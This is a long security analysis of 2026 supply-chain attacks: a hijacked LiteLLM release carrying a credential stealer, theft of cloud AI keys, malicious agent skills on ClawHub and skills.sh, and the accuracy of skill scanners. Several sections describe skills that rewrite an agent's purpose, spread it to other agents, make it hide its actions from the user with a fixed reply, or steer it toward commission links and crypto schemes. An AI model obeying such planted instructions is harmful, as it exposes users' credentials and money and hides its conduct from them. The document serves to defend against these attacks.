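Wang's account does not mention attestations for 1.107.0. PyPI accepts a Trusted Publishing upload only from the workflow that the owner registered, and the attacker used LiteLLM's own release workflow. Any attestation from that run would have been valid, and its certificate would have named LiteLLM's release repository and workflow rather than the attacker's repository, which supplied the source code.

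Unusually, the certificate would have pointed to the commit in which the attacker changed the release workflow. If the release repository was public, a user who opened that commit could have seen that LiteLLM was now being built from somewhere else, but few people look that far after a check has passed. If the run produced attestations, their entries should still be in Sigstore's public log, because removing a package from PyPI does not remove them.

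As one of its improvements after March, LiteLLM began keeping releases in a separate repository. This sensibly limits who can reach the release process, but it makes attestations less informative because they show which release workflow published the file, but not which version of LiteLLM's source code went into it. A project with this arrangement could publish the source commit alongside each release so that users could check that the commit belongs to the main repository.

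LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and switched to Sigstore's short-lived keys on 15 November. The switch removes a stored key that someone could steal, but the same attack would still have produced a valid signature, because the official pipeline would have requested it.

Trusted Publishing and Sigstore both worked as designed in October. PyPI correctly recognised LiteLLM's workflow, and the image signatures came from LiteLLM's pipeline. But a valid signature doesn't show that LiteLLM's staff meant to publish the file, or that the file was safe. For anyone vetting a package, an attestation can rule out a direct upload like the one in March, but not a release by an attacker who controls the pipeline.

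Reading the public source would not have helped either. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security company SafeDep, found none of the malicious code in LiteLLM's public repository. The repository had a `v1.107.0` tag, which pointed to clean code. In March a missing tag was a warning sign, but this time a user who checked only for a tag would have found one.

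Comparing the package with the repository did expose the attack. The wheels contained three extra files. The source archive on PyPI lacked them, but its build settings had one extra line telling the build tool to include them. No public commit to LiteLLM contained that line.

This comparison still requires judgement. Singh found that the tag pointed to code labelled version 1.108.0, while the source archive matched a later commit except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless additions that also appeared in genuine LiteLLM releases. A tool that flagged every difference would therefore have flagged safe releases too, and users would soon have learned to ignore it. Checking for new files that run whenever Python starts would give far fewer false alarms. It would also have caught LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and `agent-framework` in November, which both used such files.

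### What the malware took

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, an analysis for Microsoft (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026), traces the theft to malicious start-up files. Martin reports from the same analysis that the malware ran whenever Python started, as the malware in version 1.82.8 had in March.

The stealer collected passwords saved in browsers, login keys for remote servers, cloud credentials and the settings of AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* points out that the stealer also took the keys that LiteLLM stores for its users. If it found the address of a LiteLLM proxy's database, it copied the tables that held the keys for every model provider the proxy used.

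The malware encrypted the data before sending it, so even companies that had recorded their network traffic could not tell what was stolen. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the release on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key the computer could reach.

On Linux and macOS, a second component ran in the background. Every hour it looked up the address of the attacker's server in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied. Running pip to install a safe version would have started the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. Park therefore tells users to delete the malicious files first.

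### How many people the attack affected

The most frequently quoted figure, about 49,000 downloads, comes from Wiz, which used ClickPy, a public database of PyPI downloads. ClickPy also counts copies made by mirror sites and automated builds, so the figure doesn't support the statement in Martin's article that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users".

The 49,000 downloads also exclude Docker images. People who run LiteLLM from a Docker image usually run it as a proxy, and proxies hold the most valuable keys. The malicious images were available for longer than the PyPI files. The figure could therefore overstate the number of infected machines and still omit some of the worst infections.

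The malicious version had about 475 downloads a minute, compared with 780 a minute for the two malicious versions in March. Both attacks took place on a weekday, around midday in Europe. The lower rate might mean that more users had started to pin their versions or use cooldowns, but the comparison is too weak to show this. LiteLLM's overall traffic could have changed since March, and one machine could have downloaded both of the March versions.

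By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. There is better evidence that the attacker used what the malware stole, as Wiz found somebody testing whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models the same day.

### Stealing cloud accounts to run AI models

Security companies call this "LLMjacking". The thief runs AI models on somebody else's account, or sells access to it, and the owner gets the bill. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have faced fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and that underground markets trade in credentials for AI models.

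The best public description of how such a theft unfolds comes from other breaches in the same month. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) count at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents that month. One of them, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Wiz followed two stolen company keys that it could trace to one of these platforms.

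Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested both keys in a one-minute sweep across several organisations. The test was one request to Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, then one to Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days each key received 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently from a program checking that it was still valid.

Four days after the first test, the thief began using one of the keys heavily. The thief tried models from several companies to see which were available, then checked the account's usage limits. Over the next thirty hours, the thief made about 800,000 requests through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90% of them succeeded. The key's permissions let the thief spread requests across Amazon's regions worldwide, so rate limits blocked only about 6% of requests. The abuse ended when the key was dealt with.

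In this case, replacing the key within three days would have prevented almost all of the misuse. Wiz chose the two keys as examples, so a four-day delay may not be typical, and users of a hijacked package should replace their keys at once. Limiting the key to one region and to the models its owner needed would also have made it worth much less to the thief. A spending alert might have caught the heavy use within the first hour, but it would probably have missed the tests, because a few dozen requests a day cost very little.

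### The checks that still worked

A lock file made before 21 October or a pin to an earlier version would have kept 1.107.0 out. Docker users needed to specify the image by its hash, because an attacker can move a tag like `latest`, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags on GitHub.

Even a one-day cooldown would have protected people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI, because the malicious version was available there for less than two hours. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) went online at 13:41 UTC, 18 minutes after the freeze. According to Park, the first report came from researchers at Upwind, a security company. In March the first report seems to have come from a victim, so the October incident better supports the argument that cooldowns can work without victims to report the attack. However, pip's cooldown does not cover Docker images, so anyone who relied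 on it while running the `latest` image would still have been infected.

Restricting outgoing connections would have helped on machines where the malware ran. A LiteLLM proxy normally needs to contact its own database and the model providers it uses. If a firewall had blocked all other connections, the stealer could not have sent its data to `litellm.dev`. Such a restriction is harder to apply on a developer's laptop, which legitimately connects to thousands of sites.

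Waiting to install new releases delays security fixes, including LiteLLM's next one. The company planned to disclose a vulnerability on 27 October, six days after the attack, and enterprise customers could already get the fixed version from a private registry. Users of the public version with a seven-day cooldown would have had to wait until early November for the fix, unless they made an exception.

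LiteLLM (2026) argues that such delays are becoming more dangerous because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an exploit. It committed to releasing fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through the private registry first, starting on 27 October. This helps users with access to the registry, but everyone else still gets the fix at the same time as attackers. Anyone who overrides a cooldown to get a fix should first check that the new version contains no unexpected start-up files.

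## ClawHub and the malicious agent skills of 2026

Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, whereas the LiteLLM attackers first had to steal a publishing token or take over a release pipeline. Between 27 January and 5 February 2026, a small number of accounts published hundreds of skills on ClawHub that tricked people into installing credential stealers.

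ClawHub supplies skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. OpenClaw can run shell commands, change files and contact other services. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) points out that a hostile skill can reach almost everything on the machine unless the user confines OpenClaw to a sandbox. According to Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*, users often give the agent full access to the disk or terminal, and employees have installed it on company computers.

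### What a skill contains

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of a skill, each of which an attacker can exploit differently. A false name or description at the top of the main file, `SKILL.md`, can pass the skill off as something else. Instructions further down the file can redirect the agent, and the skill's scripts can contain ordinary malicious code.

Unlike a malicious package, a malicious skill doesn't need to contain hostile code, because its instructions can send the user or the agent elsewhere to fetch it. VirusTotal examined one such skill, "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus program flagged it, and it contained almost no code, but its instructions led users to malware by requiring them to install another program first. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub, and Mac users had to copy a command from a public text-sharing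 site.

The same text can deceive a person or an agent. People who set up AI tools are used to installing helper programs, and *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, argues that engineers are less wary of a developer site than of an email attachment. An agent with shell access may carry out the installation step itself as part of the task. In a version of the attack that Bitdefender describes, the agent shows the user a fake error message and offers the malicious command as the fix. Requiring the agent to ask before it runs anything would not help here, because users paste the command into the terminal themselves.

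### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill, a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, to 27 January. A few more followed over the next two days. Mass uploads began on 31 January, and seven accounts published 386 malicious skills.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Almost all of the 335 worked like the skill "Yahoo Finance", which had professional-looking documentation and a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install something first.

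Many of the skills were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the name. They posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, stock tools, Gmail and Google Calendar integrations, and software updaters. Koi also lists 29 skills with names that imitated ClawHub's command-line tool, such as `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`. Koi's category totals add up to 345, ten more than the campaign's 335 skills, so they are approximate.

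On Macs, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, a credential stealer that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, login keys for remote servers, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The other six skills used different methods. Two contained working Polymarket search code, but one hostile line among hundreds of genuine ones gave the attacker remote control of the machine when the user ran a search. Three asked users to install a fake authentication tool. The last was a weather assistant that sent the attacker OpenClaw's settings file, where users keep their keys for paid AI services.

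Most of the campaign was poorly hidden, and anyone who read `SKILL.md` carefully could have found a hostile command. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* reports that many of these commands were visible in the file's first paragraph, and that its team found one within minutes of looking.

The number of people who ran the malware is unknown. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, a fake skill named `clawhub` had 7,743 downloads before its removal on 3 February. Two days later, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills from one account still online, with a total of 14,285 downloads. A download doesn't show that anyone followed a skill's instructions, and the download counter was unreliable. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* reports that researchers at the security company Silverfort could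 raise a skill's count at will, because ClawHub accepted increases from anyone and did not check for repeats. They pushed a test skill to the top of its category, and other people's machines then installed and ran it. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 49 to 1,184, mainly because researchers looked on different days, some included skills that ClawHub had already deleted, and their definitions of "malicious" varied.

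| Source | Date of count | Malicious skills | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | about 1 February | 341 | all 2,857 skills on the site |
| Bitdefender | early February | almost 900 | an automated scan; nearly 20% of packages |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | the site's full history, including deleted skills |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | continued scans as the site passed 10,700 skills |
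| Guo and colleagues | 2026 | 703 | skills recovered from several sources and checked by hand |

Most of the gap between Koi's first count and Antiy CERT's comes from four more days of uploads and from the deleted skills. Bitdefender saw one account, `sakaen736jih`, publish a new malicious skill every few minutes. Antiy CERT attributes 390 skills to that account, more than Koi's first total of 341. Koi may also have missed some, since Antiy CERT dates 386 skills to the start of the mass uploads.

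The malicious share fell from 12% in Koi's first count to just under 8% in its second. The number of malicious skills more than doubled, but the number of other skills grew even faster. The percentage is uncertain because Koi does not separate skills that were still available from those that ClawHub had removed.

Besides "almost 900", Bitdefender's advisory gives a figure of "more than 800" from a later scan, and its researchers studied about 400 of those closely. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) reports that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February behaved maliciously. All three companies sell security products, and both Koi and Bitdefender used their reports to promote a free skill checker.

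*ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, reported the lowest count, with 49 of 2,556 skills judged likely to be malicious. Guo and colleagues also cite Snyk's finding of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. These figures don't necessarily contradict the others, because ClawHub had removed many of the ClawHavoc skills by 3 February, and copies of the site taken after that would contain far fewer.

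Sources also disagree about how many malicious skills the largest account, `hightower6eu`, published. VirusTotal had analysed 314 of its skills by 2 February and found all of them malicious. Bitdefender gives 354 and Antiy CERT 677. Antiy CERT's timeline gives 354 for the uploads that began on 31 January, so Bitdefender's number probably covers that first batch and 677 is the later running total. By Antiy CERT's figures, the account published 57% of all the malicious skills. Bitdefender's figures give about 40% (354 of almost 900), but they probably combine an early count for the account with a later one for the whole site.

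Antiy CERT's figure is the best available count of malicious skills published by 5 February because it includes deleted skills. Two of the twelve accounts in that count published 90% of the total. The 703 skills that Guo and colleagues checked are a firmer minimum because two security researchers read each one and confirmed that it was malicious.

### Ordinary malware and attacks on the agent

Guo and colleagues collected their 703 skills to find out what attackers do. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a false prerequisite. The malware was mostly familiar from attacks on package marketplaces, including credential stealers and programs that give an attacker remote control. But unlike most malicious packages, a malicious skill runs in the middle of a task, when a request to enter a password or install a program can look like part of the work.

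The sample probably exaggerates how uniform the attacks were. The researchers started from public reports of malicious skills, then searched for other skills by the same accounts. This method finds nearly all the skills in a large, known campaign but misses attacks from accounts that nobody has reported, which helps explain why two accounts supplied 81% of the sample. The 86.3% therefore describes only the malicious skills that people have found, and the share among undiscovered ones could be much lower.

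Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent rather than the computer. A skill called `project-init` changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user deleted the skill.

Two other skills, `moltbookagent` and `publish-dist`, tried to change the agent's purpose. A script replaced the statement of purpose in the agent's instructions with one about serving the attacker's project. It also told the agent to collect other agents' instructions and spread the project to them. A skill that claimed to build mobile apps began by ordering the agent to run certain commands, give one fixed reply and explain nothing, so a user watching the conversation would have seen little of what the agent was doing.

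Guo and colleagues argue that such attacks have no counterpart in package malware. This is true of the attempts to rewrite an agent's purpose, but less so of `project-init`, which changed Claude Code's settings to run code automatically, much as the start-up files in LiteLLM did in Python. A similar defence applies to both, which is to check what an installation has set to run automatically.

The twelve skills are a small minority, and the study does not show that any of them succeeded against a real user. They matter for vetting because a malware scanner has little to detect in a sentence that tells an agent what its purpose is. Many legitimate skills also assign the agent a role and tell it how to answer, so a reviewer has to judge whether those instructions serve the skill's advertised task.

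### ClawHub's response and what still got through

ClawHub first removed malicious skills by hand. Steinberger then added a reporting feature that let each logged-in user have up to 20 reports open at once. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported, though the threshold may have been three, as Antiy CERT's translated report puts it. Automatic hiding works quickly once people notice a problem, but someone with a handful of accounts could also hide a competitor's legitimate skill. Antiy CERT called the measures necessary but far from sufficient.

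Later in February, ClawHub began to scan skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, and a second scanner called ClawScan. It blocked downloads of skills the scanners flagged as malicious. On 1 June, it announced that NVIDIA would also help to screen skills.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five malicious skills that were still available between February and May. It did not report how many skills it examined, so this count is weak evidence of how common such skills were. Palo Alto Networks now also sells Koi's product, so Unit 42's findings and Koi's are not fully independent.

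Three of the five were ordinary malware. On 17 May one account published two supposed assistants for TradingView, a financial charting site. Both used a false prerequisite to install a credential stealer on Macs, more than three months after Koi had described the trick. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The third delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the February campaign, which was still running.

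The other two tried to make money through the agent's normal work. `money-radar` offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and to always use the links that earned the publisher a commission. The user would have taken the result for impartial advice.

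The `letssendit` skill contained instructions for agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but does not report how much money, if any, it raised. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

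`money-radar` also shows a limit of pinning. A user could pin the skill to an exact version and still get different advice every week, because the publisher could change the product list at any time. Even an honest skill can become harmful if the outside content it points to changes. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills containing placeholder web addresses that now lead to scams. Anyone vetting a skill should therefore list the outside addresses it mentions and check who controls each one.

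### Clean copies that turned malicious

In July an attacker used a more patient method on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to one GitHub account. On 2 July the attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with several skills, into `getpaperclipai`, a lookalike of the real GitHub organisation, `paperclipai`.

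The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. They were harmless at first, and users began installing them. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious set-up guide to seven places in the repository. The skills kept their names and install counts, and one ranked eighth on the site's list of trending skills that day.

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. Under their instructions, the agent would open the set-up guide only if it needed to install Paperclip. The guide contained the command that fetched a credential stealer. It also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a warning against using the genuine package. Someone who read only `SKILL.md` would have missed the guide's contents, so a review has to include every file that `SKILL.md` refers to.

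The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. A seven-day cooldown would have stopped the packages but not the skills. Counted from the skills' first listing, it would have ended on 12 July, one day after they became malicious. Even if the malicious change had restarted it, it would have ended on 18 July, two weeks before the removal. A cooldown protects people only on marketplaces where somebody is looking for malware, and in July far more people seem to have been looking on PyPI.

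By 2 August the skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity warns against reading this as the number of users, because one user can install a skill repeatedly and the total adds up several skills from the same repository. Individual skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, as would be expected if most people or agents installed the whole set together. The number of separate installations may therefore be closer to 300,000, and the number of affected people lower still. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* bases its headline on the larger figure.

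TechRadar also reports that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages that reserved names, supposedly for later attacks. Registering a name that others are likely to want or mistake for something else is called name squatting. Developers also reserve names for unfinished projects, so an empty package doesn't prove bad intent, but it gives a marketplace a reason to check the first real upload.

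### Which publisher checks would have helped

ClawHub's one-week minimum account age had little effect, because an attacker only has to wait a week and can prepare many accounts at once. A longer wait would keep out more newcomers but wouldn't stop anyone who steals an old account. Bitdefender found that one account, dating from 2016, had uploaded both clean and malicious skills and had probably been hijacked.

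An upload limit would have hindered ClawHavoc much more. If new accounts could publish only five skills a week, `hightower6eu` would have needed 136 accounts to publish 677 skills in a week. Few honest newcomers would notice this limit, and a company with a large catalogue could ask for an exception. But an attacker may not need hundreds of skills. The fake `clawhub` skill alone had thousands of downloads, and the July attacker used only a handful of skills.

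A publishing fee would do little by itself. At $25 an account, the twelve accounts Antiy CERT identified would have cost $300, less than a month's rent for Atomic Stealer. If the upload limit had also applied, the attackers would have needed 136 accounts, costing $3,400. That might deter some attackers, but the fee would also put off students and hobbyists who want to share a skill for free, especially in poorer countries. Checking identity documents would make mass registration harder still, but it would exclude people who have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym and would not stop attackers from using hijacked accounts.

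Protecting names would burden honest publishers less. A marketplace could refuse names that closely resemble its own tools or well-known projects, which would have blocked the 29 imitations of ClawHub's tool. It would have to allow unofficial skills, since a YouTube skill needs to mention YouTube, but a label such as "unofficial" would probably be enough. Asking publishers to prove that they control a web address would be of limited use, because the July attacker had registered a lookalike of Paperclip's address and could have passed the test.

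Human review would catch many false prerequisites, but it takes a lot of time. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions on the major platforms have passed 500. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 83 hours a day. Some reviews could take longer, since Antiy CERT found that the documentation of ClawHavoc skills often ran to 500 lines or more. Reviewing only a new account's first skill would take much less time, but an attacker could submit a harmless one first.

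None of these checks on publishers would have caught the change of 11 July, because the account was the same before and after. A marketplace could deal with this by serving a stored copy of the version it last checked until it has checked the next one. All publishers would wait longer for their updates to appear, and urgent fixes would need a faster route. Until marketplaces do this, users can get similar protection by saving a copy of a skill they have read and comparing any new version with it.

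Users can also refuse any skill that asks them to download a program from an unfamiliar source. This rule would have stopped the Paperclip copies and the 86% of known malicious skills that relied on a false prerequisite. Some legitimate skills need another program, but users can usually get it from the program's official site rather than the skill's link.

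## What a passing skill scan shows

Each skill on ClawHub has a security status that users can check before installing it. The best status is "Pass", which OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines as "No visible issue above low risk was found". A pass is less reassuring the more often scanners miss bad skills and the more common bad skills are.

### Three scanners and one verdict

When ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA in June 2026, it was running three scanners on every new version of a skill. One was a pattern matcher, which searches the skill's text and code for risky features such as exposed passwords, commands that delete files, or downloads from untrusted sources. It can't determine why a skill does something. For example, a backup tool and a credential stealer may both read the folder that holds a user's login keys.

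VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and services that track dangerous web addresses. These tools are good at recognising already reported malware, but an instruction in ordinary English matches no known malware, so none of them flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill. VirusTotal therefore also offers Code Insight, a language model that reads the whole skill and summarises what it would do.

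The third scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, combines pattern checks with a language model. It compares a skill's stated purpose with its instructions and the access it requests, so it could flag a note-taking skill that requests control of the browser. It doesn't run the skill, and it may not check all the code that comes with the skill.

An AI agent called ClawScan, built on OpenAI's Codex, then weighs all three results and the skill's origin and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Under the rules OpenClaw announced in February, users can still download a suspicious skill, but they see a warning. ClawScan does not simply add up the flags, and according to OpenClaw, it labelled one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings suspicious rather than malicious. However, one language model makes the final decision using evidence that another helped to produce, so both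 could make the same mistakes.

### How often the scanners agree

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, although OpenClaw had expected their flags to mostly overlap. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills listed on 31 May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them (53%), and in 81.9% of those cases only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, which is 0.69% of all skills, or 1.3% of the flagged ones.

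The scanners disagree less than these figures suggest. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 8% and the pattern matcher 7%, so SkillSpector accounted for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. It also flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern matcher flagged, which suggests that the two differ mainly in how readily they flag a skill. VirusTotal and the pattern matcher are easier to compare because they flag similar numbers of skills. Both flagged only 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance, so they do seem to detect largely different things.

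VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. The researchers say this is because malware is usually in a skill's bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while SkillSpector focuses on instructions and permissions. This is probably only part of the explanation, because SkillSpector flagged 33% of the skills labelled clean, and a tool that simply can't detect malware should flag malicious and clean skills at about the same rate. SkillSpector also had no usable result for 1,247 skills. If many of the 206 were among them, the 7% partly reflects missing results.

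ClawScan's labels also need careful reading. It labelled one skill malicious for openly promoting ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection, though these may not harm the person who installs it. It gave a clean label to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, despite a SkillSpector risk score of 100, because the skill was open about what it did.

ClawHub has since changed its scanners. Its current documentation lists ClawScan's own analysis, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G scanner. An earlier version of the page also listed VirusTotal, which ClawHub may still use internally. If it doesn't, today's audit lacks the tool that flagged most of the malicious skills in May.

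### How often the scanners are right

Scanners can all agree and still be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires people to read skills and decide which ones deserved a flag. Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested ClawHub's scanners this way in *After the Party*. They used only skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy from 20 March, which left 276 of the 61,990 skills that had results from all three scanners.

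Xiong and Zhang drew 180 skills from this pool, 80 with at least one flag and 100 with none, and included every combination of flags. Two reviewers judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills deserved a flag. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent all 276 skills.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of flag-worthy skills that the scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of the other skills that it passed. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

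| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |
| Pattern matcher | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |

The intervals account only for sampling error from drawing 180 of 276 skills, not for the larger problem that the pool was unusual. Its skills had not changed since March, and ClawHub had had three months to remove any it recognised as malicious. The rates could be quite different for newly published skills. The language-model scanner also flagged only a little over a third of ClawHub's skills, while SkillSpector flagged almost half in Koc and colleagues' data, so the two studies may not describe the same tool.

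The reviewers would also have flagged 24.16% of the skills that all three scanners passed. The published rates imply that about 39% of the whole pool deserved a flag, so passing all three scanners lowered the risk from about 39% to 24%. Using all three was hardly better than using the language model alone. Together they missed about 35% of the skills that deserved a flag, compared with 39% for the language model. But they wrongly flagged 31% of the skills that didn't deserve one, compared with 19% for the language model.

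### What a pass is worth when few skills are bad

Suppose that 1% of the skills on a marketplace are bad, and that a scanner has the language model's rates, rounded to 61% sensitivity and 81% specificity. Out of 10,000 skills, 100 are bad. The scanner flags 61 of them and misses 39. It also flags 19% of the 9,900 good skills, which is 1,881, so only 61 of its 1,942 flags, about 3%, are right. The other 8,058 skills pass, including the 39 bad ones, so a skill that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being bad, roughly half the 1% chance before the scan.

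In Xiong and Zhang's pool, 67% of the same scanner's flags were correct, because 39% of the skills there should have been flagged. When bad skills are rare, false alarms from the many good skills far outnumber the correct flags. At the same 1% rate of bad skills, the other two scanners would help a user less, since a pass from either would lower the risk only to between 0.8% and 0.9%.

This example assumes that the scanner detects bad skills as well as it detected the ones the reviewers flagged. But the reviewers judged risk, not proven malware. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, that warranted human review, so a carelessly written but honest skill could be flagged. Scanners might do better on real malware because antivirus companies already know some of it, or worse because attackers try to hide it.

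Tests of how well scanners detect malicious skills give very different results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports near-perfect results for the scanner A.I.G with the strongest language models, on a benchmark that A.I.G's developers built. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. With a language model switched on, it caught slightly fewer malicious skills and flagged 40 of the harmless ones. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* that methods which only read a skill's text or look for known signatures missed up to 89% of confirmed malicious skills.

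Benchmarks also contain a much higher share of malware than a marketplace does. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), 7,505 of the 9,740 items are malicious. With that mix, about 92% of the example scanner's flags would be right, compared with 3% on the imagined marketplace. Anyone comparing scanners should therefore look at how many harmless skills each one flags, which matters most when malware is rare.

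Hossain and colleagues also ran suspicious skills in a sandbox and recorded what the agent did. This can reveal behaviour that nobody could establish from the files alone, such as which commands the agent runs. But they ran only skills that both their own first check and a marketplace scanner had flagged, so the sandbox could not catch a skill that had passed either one. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a current one might follow or refuse different instructions.

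### Why published risk rates differ so much

The 1% in the example is an assumption. Published rates range from under 0.2% to 85%, mainly because each study counts something different. Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills in early February and found at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). Its reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 (1.9% of all skills scanned).

Snyk's scanner flagged downloads as suspicious in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, and Snyk counts these among its "critical" issues. A program from an unfamiliar GitHub user can be flagged this way, so an honest hobbyist's skill could be rated critical. The 76 confirmed payloads are a minimum, because Snyk's staff reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills.

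Snyk found 1,467 skills with a security flaw of any severity, including a password left in the text by accident, but its headline describes them all as malicious payloads. The headline also gives 36% for prompt injection, meaning hidden or deceptive instructions to the agent, while Snyk's table gives 2.6% for ClawHub.

Snyk says its critical detectors raised no false alarms on 100 leading skills from skills.sh. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Popular skills are probably tidier than average, and a scanner with a 3% false alarm rate could still raise no false alarms on 100 skills. At that rate, it would raise about 120 in 3,984 skills, more than the number of confirmed payloads.

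The lowest rate comes from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, according to *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* (2026).

| What the source counted | Share of skills | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text suggesting at least one powerful ability, such as running commands | 85% of 64,324 | Xiong and Zhang |
| A SkillSpector flag | 49% of 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
| A security flaw of any severity | 37% of 3,984 | Snyk |
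| At least one critical issue | 13.4% of 3,984 | Snyk |
| A malicious payload that a person confirmed | 1.9% of 3,984 | Snyk |
| A malicious label from ClawScan | 0.3% of 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
| Confirmed malicious behaviour | 0.16% of 98,380 | *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* |

The last three rows are the most relevant to whether a skill will steal someone's keys. Even these figures may be too low, because they leave out malicious skills that nobody has noticed. The date matters too, because Snyk made its count during the ClawHavoc campaign. The rows above the last three mostly describe how much power skills have and how carelessly people write them. This helps in deciding what to allow an agent to do, but it doesn't show that the publishers are hostile.

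The assumed rate of malicious skills also changes how often a flag is correct. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, about one in 200 flags from the scanner in the example would be correct. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results as alerts rather than labels because nobody has a reliable set of known malicious skills to check them against.

### TrojanPony: a malicious skill with three passes

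On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR reported a campaign it named TrojanPony, in which an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code and other coding agents since July. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) reports that the copies worked like the originals but also installed a credential stealer on Windows computers. Three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed one of the copies, with passes from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk.

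AIR counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware, but this is not the number of victims or separate skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 413 were forks, which are copies of another account's repository. Another 20 belonged to a genuine developer whose token the attacker had stolen.

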